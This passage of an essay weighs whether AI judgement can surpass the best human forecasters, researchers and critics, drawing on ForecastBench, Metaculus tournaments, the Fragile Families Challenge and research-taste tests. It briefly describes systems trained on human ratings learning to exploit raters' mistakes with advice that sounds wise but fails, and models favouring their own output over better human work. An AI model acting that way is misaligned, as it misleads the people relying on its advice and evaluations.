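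Such records are still a poor substitute for practice. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but never whether the ones it rejected would have. The records of a diplomatic crisis contain one outcome, whereas AlphaGo Zero could play the same position many times, trying a different move each time. An AI system could learn from history which concessions usually came before peace without learning whether they caused it.

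Another answer is to use human taste as the score, since people often recognise good work they could not produce themselves. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. This method can make a system better than people at producing what they like, but it can't show that the system has better taste, because human preference is the only standard. A system trained to get high ratings will also learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, so one that advises diplomats could learn to give advice that sounds wise but fails.

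### Cloud laws

Language is Smith's main example of "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress. Language models then learned to write fluently without anyone knowing quite how.

Language fits only half of his definition, because people can't fully explain how they speak but have an excellent intuition for it. Even five-year-olds use rules that linguists still argue about. Language models caught up with this human intuition. A better test would be a regularity that people can neither explain nor intuit.

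Protein folding is one example. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Predicting the shape from the order alone had been an open problem for 50 years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it in 2020. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024, writes that AlphaFold 2 has since predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science.

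Scientists already understood how atoms attract and repel each other, but a protein's shape was hard to predict because it depends on thousands of weak interactions at once. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, and from comparing related proteins across species. If two distant parts of a chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. A person can understand that clue, but can't weigh thousands like it at once to work out the shape. So AlphaFold is good evidence that cloud laws exist.

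Protein folding is weaker evidence against the ceiling hypothesis, because it has plenty of data and a definite answer, and hardly anyone would have called it a matter of judgement. Smith himself thinks that AI could exploit cloud laws without being much more intelligent than a person, because doing so requires a computer's capacity to hold and compare enormous amounts of data.

Go is harder for a defender of the ceiling hypothesis to dismiss. Choosing a move by feel is intuition in the ordinary sense, and machines seem to have surpassed the best people at it. The hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about all intuition, and could still hold only for judgements where practice is scarce.

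Even there, the distinction between cloud laws and judgement may not hold. Smith suggests that economics, sociology and political science might have cloud laws too. If an AI system could tell from thousands of faint signs that a general was about to turn against a president, it could be described as both exploiting a cloud law and showing good judgement. Whether such a system is possible depends partly on how many examples it would need. AlphaFold had 170,000, all governed by the same physics. Historians know of only about 500 coup attempts since 1950, and the signs may change as generals learn from the attempts that failed.

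## Can AI predict world events better than the best human forecasters?

Forecasting is the easiest kind of judgement to score, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

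Their reason is the third step in the argument for a ceiling. They think world events have a high irreducible error and people are already close to it. They say that machines win at chess because people are slow, but that speed doesn't matter for most real-world tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the prediction was hard to make precise, because they were unsure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a machine won only because people say 90% when they should say 80%, a simple formula could correct that habit, so a defender of the prediction could fairly say that people with simple tools had not lost.

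### How many questions it takes

Good forecasters' Brier scores are so close that luck can easily hide who is better. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. Ann always says 70% and Bob always says 80%. When an event happens, Ann scores 0.09 and Bob 0.04, so Bob does better. When it doesn't, Ann scores 0.49 and Bob 0.64. On average, Ann's score is better by 0.01, but Bob beats her on seven questions out of ten.

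The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0917 per question. For Ann's expected lead to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, the number of questions must be about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.0917}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 323$$

Even with 323 questions, she has only a 50% chance of passing the test. For an 80% chance, she would need about 660. If Bob were off by five percentage points instead of ten, she would need about 1,300 questions for a 50% chance. These figures assume the questions are unrelated. Ten questions about the same war provide less evidence than ten about different subjects.

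### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for consistently making unusually accurate forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from public data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability.

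Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned them in training. Researchers who instead test a system on past events have to worry about leaked answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. The lead is so small that finding the answer to just one question in 37, and scoring a perfect zero on it, would account for the whole difference. The developers also tried the system on 64 live markets, but said these were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

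On ForecastBench, AI has caught up quickly. When superforecasters took part in 2024, they clearly beat every model. In October 2025, the institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led, with a score of 0.081 against the best model's 0.101 (lower is better), but that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI, or between the superforecasters and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

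ForecastBench now reports results on an index, which converts a Brier score *B* (adjusted for the difficulty of the questions) into

$$100\times\left(1-\sqrt{B}\right)$$

Harford (2026) reported in October, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI 68.8, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. That 0.1-point gap is equivalent to about 0.0006 Brier points, which is far too small to be meaningful. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

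The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Early AI leads have also shrunk before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but three had fallen behind by April as more answers came in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these objections are sound.

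### What the market already knew

For each question taken from a market, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due, so a system could do well by copying that price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing the market price improves AI forecasts. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made the forecasts worse.

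Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was clearly more accurate once Dominus allowed for luck across so many tests. The closest were Cassi's system, which scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who scored 75.6 and had also seen the prices. Both beat the price when tested on their own, which is fair because other people had already singled them out.

So at least one AI system seems to improve on market prices by about as much as superforecasters do. But the human result depends on just 57 questions. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 Brier points (95% confidence interval about 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi beat it by 0.022. If both leads vary from question to question as much as the superforecasters' did, it would take roughly 1,500 questions each to establish that the 0.005-point difference between them was real.

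Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters were at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but one such success is little evidence of better judgement. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score of a correct forecast by only 0.006, and a wrong forecast at 100% gets the worst possible score.

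### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each of its tournaments. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026 the two groups shared 99 questions, on subjects ranging from elections to Tesla's deliveries. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on the other questions.

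On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a draw and a negative score means the professionals did better. The latest figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
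|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. These results don't prove that the teams were equally good, since the 95% confidence interval in spring, −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with either team being slightly better.

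The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the bots. In spring nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions, a bot came third in spring. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with the company behind one of the bots, compares these cups to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, though "equal" fits the team results better than "beat".

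### One forecaster or many

People disagree about whether ForecastBench favours the AI models or the human forecasters. One reader of the institute's October 2025 report objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, though they normally debate with one another and update as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

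Both objections are reasonable. A colleague can sometimes correct a mistake that most of the group share, which a median cannot do. The leading AI systems also combine several forecasts, so a median seems a fairer comparison than one person.

But Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction most strongly for human teams with tools, which the ForecastBench result doesn't test. Good Judgment wrote in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it had an open invitation to the leading AI companies to compete against its superforecasters, and that none had accepted. A contest over several months, in which both sides could discuss their forecasts and update them regularly, would be a much better test.

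### Predicting a child's life

If the best people and the best machines have similar scores, perhaps neither can do much better. The strongest evidence that even the best possible predictions can have large errors comes from sociology. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the child was 15.

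The teams had data on 4,242 families from a study that had followed the children since birth. For each family there were 12,942 variables, collected up to age nine. The teams also saw the age-15 outcomes for half the families and used them to build their models. They then predicted six outcomes for the remaining families, including the child's school grades, whether the family had suffered material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The organisers measured accuracy on families the teams had not seen:

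$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome for family *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted outcome, and *ȳ* is the average outcome among the families whose results the teams had seen. Predicting that average for every family scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average every time. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used widely varying methods but tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

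This could mean that lives are largely unpredictable, or that the teams lacked the right data. To find out, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They separate irreducible error from learning error, which comes from having too few examples to find the best rule. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables as families, so some of their error was surely learning error.

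Some of the irreducible part comes from events after the last survey, such as an unexpected death, which no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded. Some comes from facts that the survey never asked about or measured badly, and better data could remove that part. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) used Danish records on jobs, income and health to predict early death and did clearly better than earlier methods. Death is a different outcome from school grades, so this result doesn't show how far richer records would have helped in the challenge.

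The Fragile Families result is therefore evidence of a limit on how accurately anyone can predict from those surveys, but not of a limit for a system that could follow the families day by day. It also doesn't show that the best human judges have a special ability to predict, since a formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entry.

### How much room is left

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study on predicting sports results and film takings, thinks forecasting may already be near its limit. The study found that prediction markets had only 3% to 6% less error than simple statistical models. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable, while world politics has no such rules. Compared with always guessing 50%, Brier scores are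 about 0.04 points better for sports markets and 0.13 points better for Metaculus professionals.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%. He also makes three rough guesses at how good AI forecasts could get. For events that will happen but that a market of skilled people gives a 50% chance, he guesses that the best possible AI would give an average of 54%, 56% or 62%. These guesses depend on loose analogies, including one with chess, so they are more useful as illustrations than as estimates.

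The best forecasters have clearly been much less accurate about progress in AI than they could have been. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One surprise at 5% proves little, but bad luck doesn't explain years of errors in the same direction. AI specialists have sometimes done better than superforecasters on these questions, so the superforecasters weren't using all the information available.

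### What a small lead would prove

Suppose AI beats the superforecasters by 0.01 Brier points in the new superforecaster round, over enough questions to rule out luck. This would show that it is possible to do at least 0.01 points better than the superforecasters, but not how much better. It would be only weak evidence against the ceiling hypothesis, which allows for a small AI lead.

The trend would be more informative. If AI kept improving at the 2025 rate, a year after drawing level with superforecasters it would lead them by 0.016, almost as much as they led it in October 2025. If it stayed level while the same models kept getting better at mathematics, a ceiling on forecasting would become much more likely. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that such a plateau would make human-level limits more plausible for persuasion and research too.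 Reeves objects in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that this gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit. Reeves has a point, because a plateau caused by chance in world events would be weak evidence of a limit on tasks that involve less chance.

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage in forecasting is research, since an agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville now thinks judgement that is hard to quantify matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. If so, AI could forecast better than people by reading more, even if it is no better at judging what it reads. Testing its judgement separately would require giving people and AI the same documents and no access to anything else.

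A small lead could still be valuable. If a disaster has a 5% chance and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds only 0.0016 to their expected Brier score, but an insurer who believed the forecast would charge a fifth of the right price. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, though Alexander thinks speed and diligence partly explain the gain.

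None of these contests can measure the floor directly, because each real event happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a single change. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and see how often each outcome occurs. This would also give them the true probabilities, from which they could calculate how far any forecaster, human or machine, is from the best possible score.

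## Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Research is a good place to look for judgement better than the best humans', because researchers can often test whether an idea works. In politics, by contrast, nobody can rerun an election. The relevant skill is research taste, which means choosing the problems and experiments that are worth the effort.

Some tests of research judgement measure whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Others measure whether it can predict which ideas will succeed. Only the second kind could show that a model judges better than the researchers, because on the first kind a model loses marks whenever it is right and they are wrong.

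Suppose one of two proposals really is better. An expert picks it with probability *a* and a model picks it with probability *m*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$am+(1-a)(1-m)$$

If a model is scored by how often it agrees with an expert who is right 80% of the time, a flawless model will score only 80%, while a model that copies all the expert's answers, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

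### What experienced researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals to answer 45 questions, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well in tests and then fail in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

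Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and the other models were indistinguishable from chance. The test came out in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

If two equally good experts make independent mistakes and agree 77% of the time, the formula above implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A flawless model would then score 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it was right about 64% of the time. A later model that scored 95% would be better at imitating the researchers, but not necessarily a better judge.

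The 77% also makes the researchers look more reliable than they usually are. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, two researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. Even after discussion, agreement was clearly better than chance only when the researcher felt strongly confident. The test therefore consists of the unusual cases in which researchers tend to agree.

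Disagreement is again a sign of error, unless the researchers want different things. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different beliefs about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21% of cases the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which may not be an error. The misreadings and gaps in knowledge suggest that individual researchers in this young field are well below the limit.

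Some of the models' failures look easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions but only 60% overall, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. That is much worse than guessing. On those pairs, the models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5's overall score also rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

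TastyBench, an earlier test that Baig and colleagues mention, uses citations to avoid relying on anyone's opinion. It took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models through reinforcement learning and measured how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. It then gave models short descriptions of the ideas, without the results, and asked which would gain citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Even when Gemini was given each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the real one.

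But citations depend on the authors' fame and the topic's popularity as well as the quality of the ideas. Every paper in the set had at least 20 citations, so the test left out the failures that a researcher with good taste would most want to avoid. Nobody gave the same task to people, so the low scores don't show that the models were worse than human researchers.

### Guessing what an experiment will find

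Models have clearly beaten experts at one kind of scientific prediction. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. It has 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers, each paired with a version in which an expert had changed the result but kept the text coherent. An increase in some brain activity might become a decrease. The task is to pick the real summary. People chose directly, while the researchers took a model's choice to be the version whose words it gave higher probabilities.

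Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only the answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the item raised the human score to 66.2%.

The models did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the description of the background and methods too, not just noticing clumsy editing. However, models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backwards text also excelled at the test. So success doesn't seem to require a powerful model or anything like human reading, and may require only a good sense of how neuroscience experiments usually turn out.

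That is close to what intuition means in the ceiling hypothesis, and an 18-point lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that these experts were near the maximum. The models had read far more papers, though, so a defender could again attribute the lead to knowledge rather than judgement. A sense of what usually happens is also of limited practical use, because it is least reliable for the surprising results that could change the field.

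The models and the neuroscientists tended to have difficulty with different items. The correlation in item difficulty averaged only 0.15 between a model and the neuroscientists, compared with 0.75 between two models. People could therefore still correct some of the models' mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* builds on this by combining human and model answers, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

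On a harder test, models and experts did about equally well. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Without web search, the models got between 14% and 26% right, depending on the model, and specialists in the relevant fields got about 20%.

The specialists were much better than the models at knowing which of their answers to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

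For choosing research, knowing how uncertain a result is may matter more than predicting it accurately. If a yes-or-no experiment has a probability *p* of a positive result, running it lowers a well-calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score from *p*(1 − *p*) to zero. That reduction is 0.25 when the result is a toss-up but less than 0.05 when it is 95% certain. A researcher who can't tell these cases apart could spend months on experiments with predictable results.

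The models in SciPredict date from 2025 or earlier, and the way their confidence was measured may have made them look worse. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence. Luo and colleagues instead measured the difference in how predictable two summaries were to a model, and by that measure the models were more often right when they were more confident. Perhaps a model's probabilities contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence reflects poorly.

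### Which AI idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could tell which of two methods had done better on most of the tests in a conference paper that compared them. One pair, for example, might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. GPT-4.1, after training on 6,000 older pairs and with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, leading models hardly beat guessing, even with the same tool.

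Twenty-five specialists in language processing then judged 45 difficult pairs, with five people on each pair:

| Who predicted | Pairs right out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 |
| Trained system | 29 |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance. But random guessing would get 29 or more pairs right about 4% of the time, and the best experts were only two pairs behind. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would spend before committing to a project.

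Published papers are also a biased source, because researchers like to compare a new method with weaker rivals. A system could do well simply by choosing the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. It was right on 21, which is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

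The evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence that AI beats the experts. GPT-4.1's score rose from about 52% to 77% after training on 6,000 results, which supports Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI's taste has lagged because it has lacked practice with clear outcomes. A human researcher might follow only a few dozen ideas from proposal to result in a career. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since applied the same approach to models with only 8 billion parameters, using results from public leaderboards.

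Newer models show some skill without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how much a proposed change would raise or lower a small program's score on a task such as estimating taxi fares or identifying dog breeds from photographs. AI models wrote the 288 proposed changes, half of which were meant to lower the score so that the set would include plausible failures.

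Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49. Here *R*² is the squared correlation between predictions and results, so it doesn't penalise a model for making all its predictions too small, as every model did. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38 and Kimi K3, the weakest, 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. It could still be badly wrong. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to the dog-breed program that both models expected to do harm, but the change produced a large improvement.

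Bansal and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know whether an expert would do better or worse than 0.49. The maximum achievable is also unknown, because each idea ran only once and some of the variation in the results is luck. Running each idea many times would measure that luck, and therefore the irreducible error. Having the best engineers judge the same ideas would then show how close they come to the maximum, which is the measurement most needed to test the ceiling hypothesis.

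### How many ideas make up for poor taste?

Bansal and colleagues point out that, if results follow a bell curve, a judge's top choice captures on average a share √*R*² of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For Opus 5.5 that share is 70%. The best idea's advantage itself grows with the number of ideas available, which gives the following gains in standard deviations:

| Ideas to choose from | Perfect judge | Judge as good as Opus 5.5 | Judge as good as Kimi K3 |
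|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.17 |

A judge as good as Opus 5.5 choosing from about 45 ideas would do as well as a perfect judge choosing from ten. An AI system can write 45 ideas in minutes, so with only moderate taste it could match a researcher who has perfect taste but only ten ideas. A judge as weak as Kimi K3 would need tens of thousands of ideas. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good and as varied as the first ten. A system that keeps suggesting versions of the same idea would gain much less.

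It is plausible that scientists' judgement matters a lot when AI supplies the ideas, but a paper people used to cite as evidence gives no reason to believe it. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool for designing materials nearly doubled the output of a company's best scientists but barely helped the weakest, because the best could tell which suggestions were promising. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

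### Taste on the job

Researchers also use taste many times a day to decide what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on sessions from early 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. The testers picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

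Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But the testers had chosen moments at which the human had gone wrong, which favoured the models. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models won about 20% of the time. Because both sets of moments were selected by how well the human had done, neither shows who would do better on typical research decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments, although Anthropic used its own model as the judge.

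Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tried to automate its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% against the standards Epoch applies to its staff.

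Newer models still fell short in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

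This last failure is plainly one of taste, because the model could not tell better work from worse. It also weakens the argument that quantity can replace taste, because producing more work helps only if the model can pick out the better pieces. Bansal and colleagues found no such favouritism when models predicted the results of their own and other models' ideas. Perhaps models judge their own work more fairly when the question has a numerical answer, or perhaps they undervalue human work in particular.

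This test, like TASTE, could not show that a model had better taste than the people who set the standard, in this case Epoch's staff. It does show that a model can do well on ordinary benchmarks without being equally good at research. On TASTE, too, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general tasks. A lack of training on tasks without clear answers would explain this, but a limit on how good judgement can get would not.

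### Old questions and new proofs

Mathematics seems to offer a counterexample to this, because in 2026 AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, more slowly than *n*<sup>1+*δ*</sup> for any fixed *δ* above zero. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

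Another result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Somebody using Claude Fable had found it by July 2026. In the three-variable case, the conjecture concerns rules that turn three numbers into three new ones using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the first. Checking the counterexample means calculating the determinant to confirm that it is constant and nonzero, then showing that two different starting points end up in the same place, so no rule could recover both. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by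 brute force.

Tao's second remark suggests that the search needed some sense of where to look. Within a problem, a mathematician's taste is largely the feeling that one approach is promising and another is a waste of time. The system, or the people guiding it, must have had something that served the same purpose, though it need not have been better than a mathematician's taste. A person has time for perhaps a few serious attempts at a famous problem, and may spend years trying to prove a conjecture that turns out to be false. A computer can try to prove and disprove it at the same time, make thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail. We hear mostly about the successes, so it's hard to know how often the system's guesses were right.

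AI did not need taste to choose these questions. Erdős and others had asked them long before, and generations of mathematicians had decided that the answers mattered. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it in an experiment that Anthropic describes, on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered about 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. A team of Claude agents designed its own experiments and recovered 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

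These successes are strong evidence that AI can make great progress on questions people already consider worth asking, even if its own taste in questions is mediocre. To test that taste, mathematicians could mix questions posed by AI with those posed by their best colleagues, hide who wrote which, and see which ones people were still working on ten years later.

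## What could better taste mean where there is no right answer?

Nobody can prove that a lunch recommendation was right the way a mathematician can prove a theorem. Smith's examples were choosing lunch and recommending films, and on Noahpinion he suggested that it may "simply not be mathematically possible" to do much better at them than people already do. Whether that is true depends on what counts as better, because different standards have different limits. A good recommender might be one that predicts what a particular person will enjoy, one that agrees with experienced critics, or one that changes what people come to value.

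### Predicting what you will enjoy

A prediction of how much someone will enjoy a film has a right answer of a sort, because they can say afterwards how much they liked it. But people contradict themselves. If a woman gives the same film four stars half the time and three stars the other half, the best prediction is 3.5, which is always wrong by half a star.

Researchers who build recommender systems call the lowest achievable error the "magic barrier". Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, define it as

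$$B=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)}\operatorname{Var}(r_{ui})}$$

Here *r<sub>ui</sub>* is the rating that person *u* gives film *i* on a particular occasion, and *N* is the number of person–film pairs. This quantity is the irreducible error again, now measured in stars.

To measure how consistent people's ratings are, Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had 67 people rate trailers five times each. 35% gave the same rating every time, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. Jasberg and Sizov used this inconsistency to estimate the lowest possible error in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how many stars customers would give to films. Their estimate was about 0.669 stars, while the winning system's error was 0.857. Guessing each film's average rating gives an error of about 1.05, so the winner had closed roughly half the gap between that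 method and the limit.

That suggests a good deal of room for improvement, but the estimate is rough. It assumes that Netflix customers are as inconsistent about films as 67 people were about trailers. Some of the 67 may also have repeated their earlier ratings from memory, which would make the limit look lower than it is.

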